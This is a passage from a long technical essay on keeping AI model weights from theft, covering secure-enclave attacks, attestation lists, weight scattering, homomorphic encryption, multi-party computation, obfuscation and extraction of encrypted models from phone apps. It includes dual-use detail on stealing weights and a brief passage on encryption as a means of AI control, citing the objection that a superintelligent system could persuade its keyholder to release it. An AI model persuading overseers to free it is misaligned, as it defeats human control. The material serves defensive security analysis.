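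The security expert Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Some companies that use TEEs have encouraged this expectation. An Ars Technica article reposted by Wombatech (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks", and Meta as promising protection from anyone with physical access to the hardware.

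The vendors' statement is accurate, and it predates the attacks, so it isn't an excuse invented afterwards. But it means that a TEE protects a model from the operator's software and not from a determined operator with physical access to the hardware, so whether the protection is good enough depends on who has the machine.

### A guarded data centre

TEE.fail seems a modest threat to model weights in a well-run data centre, unless the attacker is a state that has recruited the right employees or tampered with the machines before delivery. Few people there can open a server, and colleagues or security cameras may catch anyone who does. A technician who fits an interposer also needs control of the operating system, which another team may manage. The cloud company itself would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain from one customer's model.

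The guards do not help if the broker accepts any genuine chip. The thief in the earlier example attacked a server he had bought, in his own workshop, so he never had to enter a data centre. The broker also has to check that the report comes from a guarded machine.

Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a simple way to do this. Each processor has a unique chip ID, which the manufacturer's certificates tie to its attestation key. The organisation running the data centre signs a list of its chip IDs, and the broker checks each report against it. A key stolen from any other chip then fails, because its certificate shows an ID that isn't on the list. The check added about five milliseconds to verifying an Intel report. The organisation can also remove a chip from the list at once, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

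One alternative, Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, works in much the same way but only for Intel processors. AMD lets registered cloud companies, but apparently not other organisations, sign reports with a key that identifies them. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) relies on a separate security chip in the host (a TPM), which is slower, taking about 300 to 550 milliseconds per report, and has flaws of its own. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public register of chips and their locations. Its members add machines by majority vote after inspecting them or collecting other evidence.

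All of these checks depend on people being honest and careful. Sakurai's signed list shows that an organisation once registered a chip, but not where the chip is now. If a thief carries a registered server out of the building, its reports stay valid until someone notices and removes it from the list. An insider who extracts a registered chip's key can forge reports under that chip's ID from anywhere. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, and recommends resetting a machine's keys on delivery in case someone extracted them on the way. Even so, a list of approved chips takes little effort, and it means a thief has to break into a particular building instead of just buying a server.

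### A customer who owns the machine

A customer who licenses a model to run on his own premises has the server, the administrator's password and plenty of time to attempt an attack. Restricting the model to approved chips doesn't stop him, because his chip is approved. He can also practise the attack on an identical machine first.

An interposer costs about $1,000, which is almost nothing compared with the cost of training a model. The attack takes skill, but a company or government that can afford a frontier model can hire people with that skill.

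The hardware protection would still probably stop a leak like Mistral's, because few employees can attach equipment to a production server unnoticed. It also protects against an intruder who reaches the customer's network from outside. A customer who attacks the hardware can't claim afterwards that he copied the model by accident, which strengthens the owner's position in court, though lawsuits are little use against a foreign government. But a model owner who sends weights to a customer with both the motive and the resources to steal them should assume that the customer can get them.

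### Are the weights encrypted in GPU memory?

The attacks above target the CPU's memory, but a running model's weights are mostly in the GPU's memory. The H100 restricts access to its GPU memory but does not encrypt it.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says they do. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that both Hopper and Blackwell only control access to memory, because decrypting the weights on every read would be too slow. It cites *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu et al., 2025), but that paper examined Hopper. Yin and Wang's view that a B300 uses a firewall rather than encryption is better evidence because they tested a Blackwell chip. Their speed measurement doesn't settle the question, though, because they timed large matrix multiplications, which depend mainly on arithmetic and might hide a small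 memory delay. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as "protected" in GPU memory, which is true of either design. NVIDIA's description of Blackwell does not mention memory encryption.

It is well established that the weights are unencrypted but blocked from outside access on Hopper. The same is likely true on Blackwell, and an owner should plan on that basis for both.

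Unencrypted GPU memory may still be harder to attack than a processor's encrypted memory. An interposer needs a memory slot, and an H100 has none because its memory is inside the chip's package. The firewall is weaker than encryption against a flaw in the GPU's own firmware or access controls, because an attacker who used the flaw to get past the firewall would find unencrypted weights, whereas encryption might leave them with only ciphertext.

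### Scattering the weights

Jain and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed CloakLM, published in June 2026, to make a raw copy of GPU memory harder to use. Serving software normally stores a model's layers in order, each in one long stretch of memory, so a thief who copies the memory can work out where each layer begins and reassemble the model. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in two-megabyte pages. The legitimate program has a map of the pages and runs as usual. CloakLM also fills the connection between processor and GPU with dummy traffic, which slows down anyone copying the memory through it.

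The researchers tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs with models of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it cut the share of memory stored in continuous stretches from 91% to 2%. The researchers rebuilt 11 gigabytes of weights from a memory copy in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. They also simulated an attack that taps the connection to the GPU to steal a small image classifier. CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing because the classifier chooses between two answers.

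The overhead was low. Shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and did not measurably slow the model's answers when done at most once every thousand steps. The dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. It lengthened the theft of 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes, but this delay offers little protection when a service keeps the same weights in memory for weeks.

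The researchers tested CloakLM's scattering against a fairly weak attack. The simulated thief knew the model's architecture and had a correct answer to compare with, but searched by trying different orders of the pieces. Sixty-four megabytes is 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32! (about 2.6 × 10^35) orders, so this search was bound to fail. A better attacker would look for clues inside the pages. Each page contains about a million unaltered weights, and if the model started as a public one, the attacker could compare each page with the public version to find its place. The researchers did not test this.

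CloakLM's stated aim is to raise the thief's costs, not to provide secrecy. It assumes that the host computer can be trusted, because anyone who controls it can read the map of the pages. It may therefore be a useful extra layer against an outsider who copies GPU memory, but it doesn't protect weights from a customer who runs the machine. The tests used the L40S, which lacks a TEE, so they don't cover CloakLM together with NVIDIA's confidential mode.

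### Better hardware and shorter-lived keys

Randomised memory encryption would remove the weakness behind TEE.fail. Intel's older SGX for personal computers randomised its encryption with a value that changed on every write. That version protected at most 512 megabytes, and Intel dropped this design when it extended SGX to a terabyte of server memory. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the encryption in existing processors. Sakurai does not consider a hardware fix realistic as of 2026.

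Partial fixes are available sooner. Recent Xeons have an integrity mode that Intel recommends against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. It doesn't stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic, and TEE.fail worked on the fifth-generation Xeon, which offers this mode. Programmers can also mix a changing counter into sensitive data before storing it, so that equal values no longer produce equal ciphertext. This takes extra memory, but a loader would need it only for its keys, not for a terabyte of weights. The owner also has to trust Intel to take the same precaution in its attestation software, because the Provisioning Certification Key leaked from there.

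A tamper-resistant enclosure defends directly against physical access. Banks keep important keys in hardware security modules, sealed boxes that erase their contents when someone opens them. Rob Stubbs, a commenter on Schneier's post, suggests that TEEs would need similar mechanisms to resist physical attack. An enclosure around a GPU server would have to let out a lot of heat, allow technicians to replace failed parts, and erase the weights as well as the keys. An enclosure is still the most relevant defence for a machine on a customer's premises, since it doesn't depend on the customer's goodwill. Soldering the memory to the board would also make an interposer harder to fit, but another commenter points out that an attestation can't prove the memory is soldered.

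Short-lived keys do little to stop a thief with a forged attestation report, because he needs the data key only once and can then ignore any deadline for renewing permission. Encrypting each customer's copy with a different key doesn't help much either, because every copy contains the same weights. Replacing attestation keys often would limit how long a stolen one is useful, unless the thief can compute the new key from something he already has, as he can with AMD's seed.

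Limiting when the broker releases keys is more useful. If the owner expects three launches this month, on three known chips, the broker can refuse a fourth request or wait for a person to approve it. The thief then has to forge a report for one of those chips at the right moment. This works well with a list of approved chips in a guarded data centre, but a customer who owns the machine can wait for an approved launch and attack that one.

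## Can a model be run without ever being decrypted?

A customer can steal a model from their own server because the weights, or the key to them, are stored on it in readable form. Cryptographers know several ways to run a model without making either readable on the server. The calculation takes half a page for a model with two weights, but for a language model the best systems are still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Most of these systems also protect the user's question rather than the weights.

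### A model with two encrypted weights

Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 2, and outputs 3x₁ + 2x₂ for the input (x₁, x₂). Its owner wants to run it on another party's computer, the host, without revealing the weights. Pascal Paillier published a public-key encryption method in 1999 that makes this possible.

The owner chooses two secret primes, 5 and 7, and publishes their product n = 35 and the number g = 36. To encrypt a number m, the owner picks a random r and computes

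E(m) = g^m × r^n mod n²

where "mod n²" means the remainder after division by n², here 1,225. For the weight 3 the owner picks r = 2. Then 36³ leaves 106, 2³⁵ leaves 18, and their product, 1,908, leaves 683. The weight 2, with r = 3, becomes 222. Without the random r, the host could encrypt every likely weight with the public key and see which result matched.

The host receives 683 and 222. For the inputs 4 and 5 it computes

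683⁴ × 222⁵ mod 1,225 = 47

Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, and raising a power of g to the fourth power multiplies its exponent by four. So 47 is an encryption of 3 × 4 + 2 × 5, although the host never saw the 3, the 2 or the answer.

To decrypt it, the owner uses the secret primes to find 12, the smallest number divisible by both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1. Raising 47 to the power 12 cancels the random part and leaves 666. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 19, which is the remainder when 12 times the answer is divided by 35. The owner undoes the factor of 12 by multiplying by 3, since 3 × 12 = 36, which has a remainder of 1 when divided by 35. Multiplying 19 by 3 gives 57, and dividing that by 35 leaves a remainder of 22, the correct answer.

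Anyone can factor 35, so real keys use an n of 2,048 bits or more. A large quantum computer could factor that too.

Paillier's method can add two encrypted numbers and multiply an encrypted number by a known one, but it cannot multiply two encrypted numbers. This is enough for the host to compute one layer of a network, but not the second, which requires multiplying the first layer's encrypted results by encrypted weights.

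### CKKS and its errors

Fully homomorphic encryption removes this limit by letting a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers as many times as necessary. Craig Gentry described the first such scheme in 2009. *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a user encrypts the input, a server runs the model on it, and only the user can decrypt the prediction.

Most work on language models uses CKKS, a scheme from 2017 named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It works with approximate numbers. Take a secret key s = 7, a modulus of 100,000 and a scale of 100, so that 1.5 becomes 150. The keyholder picks a random a = 12,347 and a small error of 1, and computes

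b = 150 + 1 − 12,347 × 7, which leaves 13,722

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). To decrypt it, the keyholder computes 12,347 × 7 + 13,722 = 100,151, which leaves 151, or 1.51. The error makes the answer slightly wrong, but it prevents others from solving for s, as in ML-KEM.

Real CKKS replaces these numbers with polynomials of 65,536 coefficients, and one ciphertext holds up to 32,768 values. ML-KEM's polynomials have only 256 coefficients. Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices works better on larger polynomials, so anyone planning to rely on CKKS for many years has more reason to follow that research than an ML-KEM user does.

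Each multiplication uses up part of the modulus. Suppose the second number is 2.0, stored with its own error as 201. The product of the stored numbers is 151 × 201 = 30,351, which has a scale of 10,000 and stands for 3.0351. The server divides by 100 to restore the scale, and the modulus shrinks from 100,000 to 1,000, which is too small to hold the next product. Cryptographers call each available multiplication a level, and a ciphertext with no levels left needs bootstrapping before the server can multiply it again.

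Bootstrapping means running the decryption formula on encrypted data. The server receives an encrypted copy of the secret key s and uses it to compute a × s + b without seeing s. The result is the same number in a new ciphertext with a larger modulus and slightly more error. Bootstrapping also requires an extra assumption, called circular security, that it is safe to publish the key encrypted under itself.

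Kanpak and Unat (2026) report in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* that a bootstrap takes about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. In their system, each bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100 and provides 13 usable levels. Generating one token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, at first required 11,751 bootstraps. They reduced this to 1,072, mainly by storing earlier results in encrypted form. A token still takes 544 seconds, and the bootstraps account for about 395 of them at 368 milliseconds each.

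### Why softmax is expensive

A neural network also needs operations that are neither addition nor multiplication. The attention step of a language model, for instance, uses softmax to turn a list of scores xᵢ into shares that add up to one:

softmax(xᵢ) = e^xᵢ ÷ (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + …)

CKKS provides neither exponentials nor division, so engineers approximate them with polynomials, which need only additions and multiplications. A polynomial can be accurate over a limited range, but keeping that accuracy over a wider range requires a higher degree and therefore more multiplications. Outside the range it was designed for, its output may be far from the correct value.

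Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, use a method that keeps the range of values small. For the scores 0 and −4, the server first divides by 4, giving 0 and −1, and approximates their exponentials as 1 and 0.368. It then divides both numbers by the square root of the sum of their squares and squares the results, which gives 0.881 and 0.119. Repeating these last two operations gives 0.982 and 0.018, the correct softmax of the original scores. The method approximates the exponential with a polynomial of degree 15 and the division by the square root with one of degree 128.

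Language models make this harder because a few of their internal values are very large. Park and colleagues found inputs as large as 2,244 to one kind of layer. Adding a few fixed tokens before the user's prompt reduced the maximum to 7.65, and a rotation of the internal values spread the remaining large ones over many coordinates. In simulations of the resulting precision, they found no loss of quality in Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, two open-weight models from Meta. An unusual prompt could still produce a value outside the expected range. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar ranges overall in two collections of ordinary text, but its implementation adds safety margins because this doesn't guarantee that every input will fit.

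A server that cannot read its data cannot take shortcuts that depend on it. To choose the next token under encryption, Kanpak and Unat's server has to process every token in the vocabulary. Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation they need. A server that couldn't tell which weights a token needed would have to use all of them.

The operation that slows encrypted inference most seems to vary by system. Bootstraps take the most time in Kanpak and Unat's system. *MOAI* (2026) lists roughly 24 seconds for a layer of Llama-3-8B, of which three large matrix products take 18.3 seconds and the separately listed bootstraps take 3.4. In Park and colleagues' system, attention takes more time than everything else combined. These differences probably come from how each group arranges numbers inside the ciphertexts, so a faster bootstrap would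 help some systems much more than others.

### From handwritten digits to Llama

In 2016 Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Princeton showed in *CryptoNets* that a neural network could classify encrypted images. Their network recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. One PC could process a batch of up to 4,096 images in 250 seconds, or about 59,000 images an hour, but a single image also took 250 seconds. They avoided difficult functions by making squaring the only non-linear step, and kept the network shallow enough not to need bootstrapping. Squaring was still the most computationally demanding operation, according to *SEALion* (2019).

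By 2026, researchers had run encrypted language models with up to eight billion parameters. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveys 20 such systems based on the CKKS encryption scheme. Only about a fifth ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted.

Comparing speeds requires care because a language model works in two stages. It first reads the prompt, processing all the tokens together, and then generates its reply one token at a time. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the fastest results for reading a prompt with Llama-3-8B. Its best time for 128 tokens, 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, is slightly slower than the 20 seconds that Sylph's developers reported for a specialised multi-GPU version of their system. For generation, the main figures come from Park and colleagues, *Cachemir* (2026), *ROSETTA* (2026), and Kanpak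 and Unat.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reading the prompt | Each new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 94.5 s for 128 tokens | – |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100s | 25.3 s for 128 tokens | – |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 366.4 s for 128 tokens | – |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s for 4,096 tokens, 128 of them encrypted | 33 s |
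| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | – | under 100 s |
| *ROSETTA* | Three models, up to Llama-3-8B | GPU | – | 1.3–6.8 minutes |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 1 H100 | 4,630 s | 544 s |

Park and colleagues estimated their 33 seconds by timing one of the model's 32 layers and multiplying by 32, and they left out the choice of the next token. The Cachemir figure is also an estimate, the sum of separately timed parts. Kanpak and Unat's system looks much slower, but it is the only one in the table that generates text without the keyholder's help between tokens. They project that the bootstraps alone would take about 26 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B.

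At 33 seconds a token, a reply of 300 tokens takes two and three-quarter hours. An unencrypted model of this size produces one in a few seconds. Al Badawi and colleagues say encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. A rough calculation supports this. The weights of Llama-3-8B take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. The 94.5 seconds that You and colleagues need is about 20,000 times as long. By comparison, well-configured hardware isolation usually slows inference by a few percent.

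The speed is improving quickly. In 2025 another group took 295 seconds to read 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B on eight H100s, according to Park and colleagues. You and colleagues are nearly twelve times faster, also using eight H100s. Almost all of that gain came from better algorithms and software, which may not keep improving at this rate. Using eight GPUs instead of one made the model only about 3.7 to 4 times as fast. A model with a trillion parameters would also be 125 times the size of the largest one tested.

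In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that homomorphic encryption was not ready for inference at this scale, and for now that still seems right. Even Al Badawi and colleagues, who work at Duality, a company that sells the technology, call it impractical for many applications in which a person is waiting for the answer.

### Most of these systems do not hide the weights

Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the server's weights, and Kanpak and Unat's server also holds them unencrypted. *FHEON* (2025) calls this arrangement typical, because the company running the service usually owns the model. The server cannot read the user's question, but an intruder who breaks into the server can copy the weights as easily as from any other machine.

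The same mathematics can protect the model instead of the user's data. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) distinguishes between settings with encrypted queries and settings with encrypted weights. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) describes a mixed case that protects the user's data rather than the developer's model. The server adapts a model to the user's encrypted data, so the small set of additional weights is encrypted while the original model is not.

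The times in the table are therefore probably too low for an owner who wants to hide the weights. If the weights are encrypted too, the large matrix products in every layer after the first multiply encrypted values by encrypted weights instead of known numbers. Park and colleagues describe this as much more computationally demanding.

Encrypted weights also need far more memory. With the settings in Cachemir, a ciphertext contains two polynomials of 65,536 coefficients, with up to 1,763 bits for each coefficient:

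2 × 65,536 × 1,763 bits ≈ 28.9 megabytes

The ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, so each number takes about 880 bytes instead of two. At that rate, the eight billion weights of Llama-3-8B would fill seven terabytes, or the memory of 88 H100s. An owner could reduce this by using a smaller modulus, which leaves fewer levels, but the encrypted weights would still be many times larger than the original file.

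Some systems gain speed by sending intermediate results back to the user, who decrypts them, performs the non-linear step and encrypts the results again. This can expose the model's weights. In a layer that computes y = Wx, each row of W has as many unknowns as x has entries, so a user who sees enough pairs of x and y can find W by solving linear equations. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a system of this kind and does not claim to keep the model confidential, because a determined user could extract it.

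### The keyholder has to take part in every answer

If Mistral had given its early-access customer a version of its model with homomorphically encrypted weights, the employee who leaked the files would have posted terabytes of useless numbers. But the customer couldn't have read the model's answers either. In the two-weight example, the host ends up with 47 and needs the owner to decrypt it to get 22. With the decryption key, the host could read the answer itself, but it could also read the weights.

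The owner therefore has to decrypt something for every reply. In systems that choose each token outside the encryption, the owner has to decrypt once per token. Kanpak and Unat calculate that generating 16 tokens this way with GPT-2 small would keep the keyholder online for 4.72 hours. If the server chooses the tokens under encryption, the keyholder has to decrypt only the finished reply.

The owner also has to be careful about what to decrypt. A dishonest host could send 683, the encrypted weight, instead of 47, the encrypted answer, and get back the weight 3. The owner could check that each result looks like a real answer, but would then see all the user's replies. To keep a reply private, the host can add an encrypted random number to it, say 9, so that the owner sees 31 and the host subtracts 9 to get 22. However, the host can disguise the weight in the same way, so that the owner sees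 12 and can't tell that it was a 3. A mathematical proof that the host ran the right calculation would solve this, but it would require even more computation.

Another problem with CKKS is that its errors contain information about the key. In the earlier example, the host knows a = 12,347 and b = 13,722. If the keyholder returns the exact decrypted number, 151, the host can compute 151 − 13,722, which leaves 86,429, and divide it by 12,347 to find the secret key, 7. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio described this kind of attack in 2021. It doesn't affect Kanpak and Unat's system, because their user decrypts the reply and never returns the result to the server. An owner who decrypts replies for a customer's server should prevent the attack by returning only the finished text or adding fresh random noise first.

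The machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask saw the need for a keyholder as an advantage. In a 2017 tutorial with example code for a very small network, he proposed encrypting a neural network's weights so that a human with the key could control it. The network could learn and make predictions while encrypted, and the human would decide whether to decrypt individual predictions or the network itself. Someone who stole the encrypted network could not use it.

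A LessWrong commenter discussing *Building Safe A.I* objected that encryption doesn't solve the problem of controlling a superintelligent system, because the system could persuade the keyholder to release it. The objection seems correct, since the key controls who can read the answers but not how the answers affect them. But it matters less for preventing theft or enforcing licenses, where the owner is worried about the people who hold the files.

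A more serious problem for licensing is that an owner who takes part in every answer could usually run the model itself. An ordinary online service also keeps the weights away from customers and lets the owner filter requests and end access, and it takes about 10,000 times less computation. Homomorphic encryption is better only if the owner needs to use somebody else's hardware and doesn't trust it. It does not suit a customer like Los Alamos, whose classified network cannot send results to OpenAI for decryption.

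### Splitting the model between computers

Secure multi-party computation avoids a single keyholder by dividing the secret among several computers. Cryptographers developed the general theory in the 1980s. To share the weight 3 between two computers, the owner picks a random number below 101, say 40, gives it to computer A, and gives 64 to computer B. The two shares add up to 104, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 101. Each share alone is a random number, so it reveals nothing about the weight.

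The computers can multiply the weight by a known input of 4 without exchanging data. A computes 40 × 4 = 160, which leaves a remainder of 59 when divided by 101, and B computes 64 × 4 = 256, which leaves 54. The two remainders add up to 113, which leaves the correct answer, 12.

When both the weight w and the input x are secret, the computers have to communicate. They prepare in advance by obtaining shares of two random numbers, p and q, and of their product. For each multiplication they reveal only w − p and x − q, which look random because nobody knows p or q. They then use the identity

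w × x = pq + (w − p)q + (x − q)p + (w − p)(x − q)

With w = 3, x = 4, p = 5 and q = 7, this gives 35 − 14 − 15 + 6 = 12. Each computer can work out its share of the right-hand side by itself, so neither learns w or x.

Every layer of multiplications therefore requires an exchange of messages, and softmax requires many. The arithmetic is much faster than under homomorphic encryption, but the network becomes the bottleneck. If a protocol needs 1,000 exchanges for each token and each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, the computers spend 50 seconds per token waiting for messages.

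*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation as "too slow for interactive serving". *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists times for running LLaMA-7B of about 200 seconds with PUMA, a system from 2023, and 832 seconds with BumbleBee. In its 200 seconds, PUMA processed eight input tokens and produced one output token, and the computers exchanged about 1.8 gigabytes of data. A second output token took another 164 seconds and two more gigabytes. At that rate, a 300-token reply would require around 600 gigabytes of traffic.

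These protocols can protect the weights as well as the input. In *EncFormer* (2026), a server supplies the model, a client supplies the question, and every intermediate value is either encrypted or split between them. Both know the architecture, and the protocol assumes that both follow the rules, though each may study the messages it receives. Protocols that also withstand cheating exist, but they require more computation and communication. The model's owner must again be online for every answer.

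An owner who doesn't want to take part could instead split the weights into shares held by two cloud companies. Neither company could read the model alone, and an intruder would have to break into both. *Private Image Analysis with MPC* (2017) points out that the model can also be trained this way, so that nobody ever sees the finished weights. The security depends on the companies not colluding, because they could recover every weight by adding their shares together, and the owner couldn't detect it.

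Two competing companies in different countries probably wouldn't collude to steal a customer's model. That assumption is weaker against a state that can break into both companies or order both to hand over their shares. It fails if both run the same vulnerable software or if one administrator has access to both companies' computers. Splitting the model between the owner and a licensed customer is safer because the owner won't collude with a thief, but then the owner has to exchange gigabytes with the customer for every few words the model processes.

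### A program that anyone can run and nobody can read

Obfuscation would remove the need for a keyholder or a second computer. An obfuscator turns a program into an unreadable version that still runs, so the customer could run a model on any machine and read the answers directly.

An ideal obfuscator would rewrite a program so that anyone holding the new code could learn no more from it, in a reasonable time, than they could by running the original on inputs of their choice and seeing the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

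Their proof constructs a program whose own code gives it away. Choose two secret random numbers, α and β, of 128 bits each, and consider two programs:

- C(x) returns β if x = α, and 0 otherwise.
- D(Q) takes another program Q as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

Somebody who can only submit inputs to C cannot distinguish it from a program that always returns 0, because the chance of guessing α is one in 2^128. D doesn't help them, since they would have to write a program that turns α into β without knowing either number.

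Anyone who has the obfuscated code for C can immediately distinguish it from the program that always returns 0 by giving the code to D as input. D returns 1 for C and 0 for the other program. No obfuscator can prevent this, because the obfuscated version of C must still turn α into β to be a correct copy. The proof combines C and D into a single program with a switch, and uses an extra encryption technique to let the program examine its own code. D can also return a secret password instead of 1, so that the code reveals something valuable.

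This result rules out a universal obfuscator, but it does not show that a particular neural network can't be obfuscated. Networks are not normally designed to output secrets when given their own code. But a developer can't assume that a general method will hide everything about a model, and would need a separate argument for that model.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same 2001 paper suggested a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give identical answers to every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version was made from. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1.

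This definition protects a model's weights if some program of the same size gives the same answers without exposing them. The obfuscated model must look like an obfuscated version of that program, so it can't expose the weights either. In this sense, it hides as much as any obfuscation of that size could. But nobody knows whether such a program exists for a given language model, so the definition doesn't guarantee that the weights are safe.

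For years it was also uncertain whether indistinguishability obfuscation was possible. Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013, using new mathematical tools, but other researchers soon broke several versions of those tools. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, gave a construction and proved it secure if four problems are hard. The first is solving equations with small errors, which also underlies ML-KEM. The second is similar, except that a few equations are completely wrong and the rest are exact. The third concerns elliptic curves, and the fourth is predicting the output of a very simple kind of random-number generator.

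Cryptographers had already studied all four problems for other purposes, so this was a major theoretical advance. A large quantum computer could break the construction by solving the elliptic-curve problem. The proof also assumes that the problems are harder than usual, because it considers every possible input to the program, and the number of inputs doubles with each additional bit.

A language model has many input bits. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so it takes 17 bits to specify one token and 2,176 bits to specify a 128-token prompt. Generating one token takes about eight billion multiplications, each made up of dozens or hundreds of elementary logic operations, for a total of around a trillion operations.

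Working obfuscators are nowhere near this scale. In 2025 Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi proposed Diamond iO, a simpler lattice-based design, and released code for it. The code handles only toy programs, and the design depends on newer, less tested assumptions. Nobody seems to have fully implemented the Jain, Lin and Sahai construction. As of late 2026, no general-purpose obfuscator appears to have run even a digit-recognising network like CryptoNets, let alone a language model.

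If the customer ran the model under homomorphic encryption, the developer could obfuscate only the short program that decrypts the answer. That program would contain the secret key, but it would decrypt only results that came with a proof that the correct calculation produced them, so the customer couldn't use it to decrypt the weights. Garg and colleagues used a similar combination to extend their obfuscator from simple programs to all programs. The keyholder would no longer have to decrypt each answer, but the model would still run about 10,000 times more slowly, and even the short program is too complicated for existing obfuscators.

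### Why perfect obfuscation would not stop copying

If Meta had distributed LLaMA as a perfectly obfuscated program, someone could still have posted it on 4chan, and anyone who downloaded it could have run it. An obfuscated program works for anybody who has the file, so a thief would get a working model, which is what most thieves want.

Perfect obfuscation would help prevent misuse, because a person who can't find the weights can't remove the safeguards trained into them. The developer could also put filters for questions and answers inside the program, where nobody could remove them. Someone with a copy of the program could still look for prompts that get past the filters, or try to train a new model on the program's answers.

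To restrict who runs the program, the developer has to build in a key check. The program could take a question and a digital signature, and answer only if the signature shows that the developer approved the question. It would need to contain only the developer's public key, which a thief could not use to forge signatures. Without obfuscation, a thief could delete the check from the code. Perfect obfuscation would prevent this by making the check impossible to separate from the model.

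With this design the developer again has to take part in every answer, though producing a signature takes far less than a second. The developer can sign a short fingerprint of the question without seeing the question, but then they don't know what they are approving. The alternative is to give each customer one licence key that works for every question. The customer can then run the model offline, but an employee can post the key online together with the program. If each customer's key is different, the developer can find out whose key leaked, but can't stop people from using it, because the copies already downloaded will still accept it.

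A customer can get around an expiry date by setting the computer's clock back. They can get around a limit on the number of answers by saving a copy of the program before using it and restoring that copy when the limit runs out. To enforce either limit, the developer needs a clock or counter that the customer can't reset, in a tamper-resistant chip or on the developer's server.

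## How well do locks hold on devices the user owns?

Developers already ship encrypted models to millions of phones, even though obfuscation isn't practical yet. Much like a customer with a licensed model on his own server, the phone's owner has the encrypted file, the machine that decrypts it and as much time as he likes. Phones are also cheap, and buyers don't have to say what they want them for. The locks on such devices make the file harder to copy, but researchers acting as skilled owners have got past many of them.

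### Encrypted models in phone apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 that kept a machine-learning model on the phone, often to recognise faces or read identity cards. In 602 of these (41%), the model was not encrypted, so anyone could copy it by unpacking the app. The other 866 contained files whose bytes looked almost perfectly random, which is a sign of encryption.

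The researchers then tried to recover the encrypted models from 82 apps. They installed each app on their own phone and used Frida, a common tool for inserting code into a running program. An app usually decrypts its model into one large block of memory, so the inserted code copied large blocks just before the app released them. Many apps had not erased the model by then.

The researchers got the model to run in only 29 of the 82 apps, partly because many banking and loan apps required a local bank account or phone number. They recovered 18 models from those 29 apps, or 62%, although the paper gives 66%. Many apps buy the same model from the same supplier, so 347 apps in total used the 18 models.

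The sample was small, and the researchers chose many of the apps partly because other apps used the same models, so the percentage is a rough guide at best. The tool was also deliberately simple, and a more patient attacker might have found the models in the 11 cases where it did not recognise or reach them in memory.

Extra layers of encryption did not protect the models. One loan app encrypted each model, then packed the files together and encrypted the package, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. Another app also encrypted the code that decrypted its model, and the researchers found the model by copying the app's whole working memory. The makers of a malware detector left the model readable and encrypted the description of its inputs instead, but the researchers recovered that description from the app's decryption function.

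Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies and heard back from five. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those two was waiting for better hardware.

These apps are several years old, but the problem persists. In 2025 a developer published decrypted copies of safety files that Apple ships with the language models on its devices. The files contained filtering rules, not model weights. Apple had encrypted them, but its devices had to decrypt them to apply the rules.

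### Why an app cannot keep its key from the owner

AES protects a file from someone who lacks the key. A phone app that runs an encrypted model offline has to contain the encrypted model, some way of obtaining the key, and the code that decrypts the model. The phone's owner therefore has all three, and can let the code run and copy the decrypted model without understanding how the code works.

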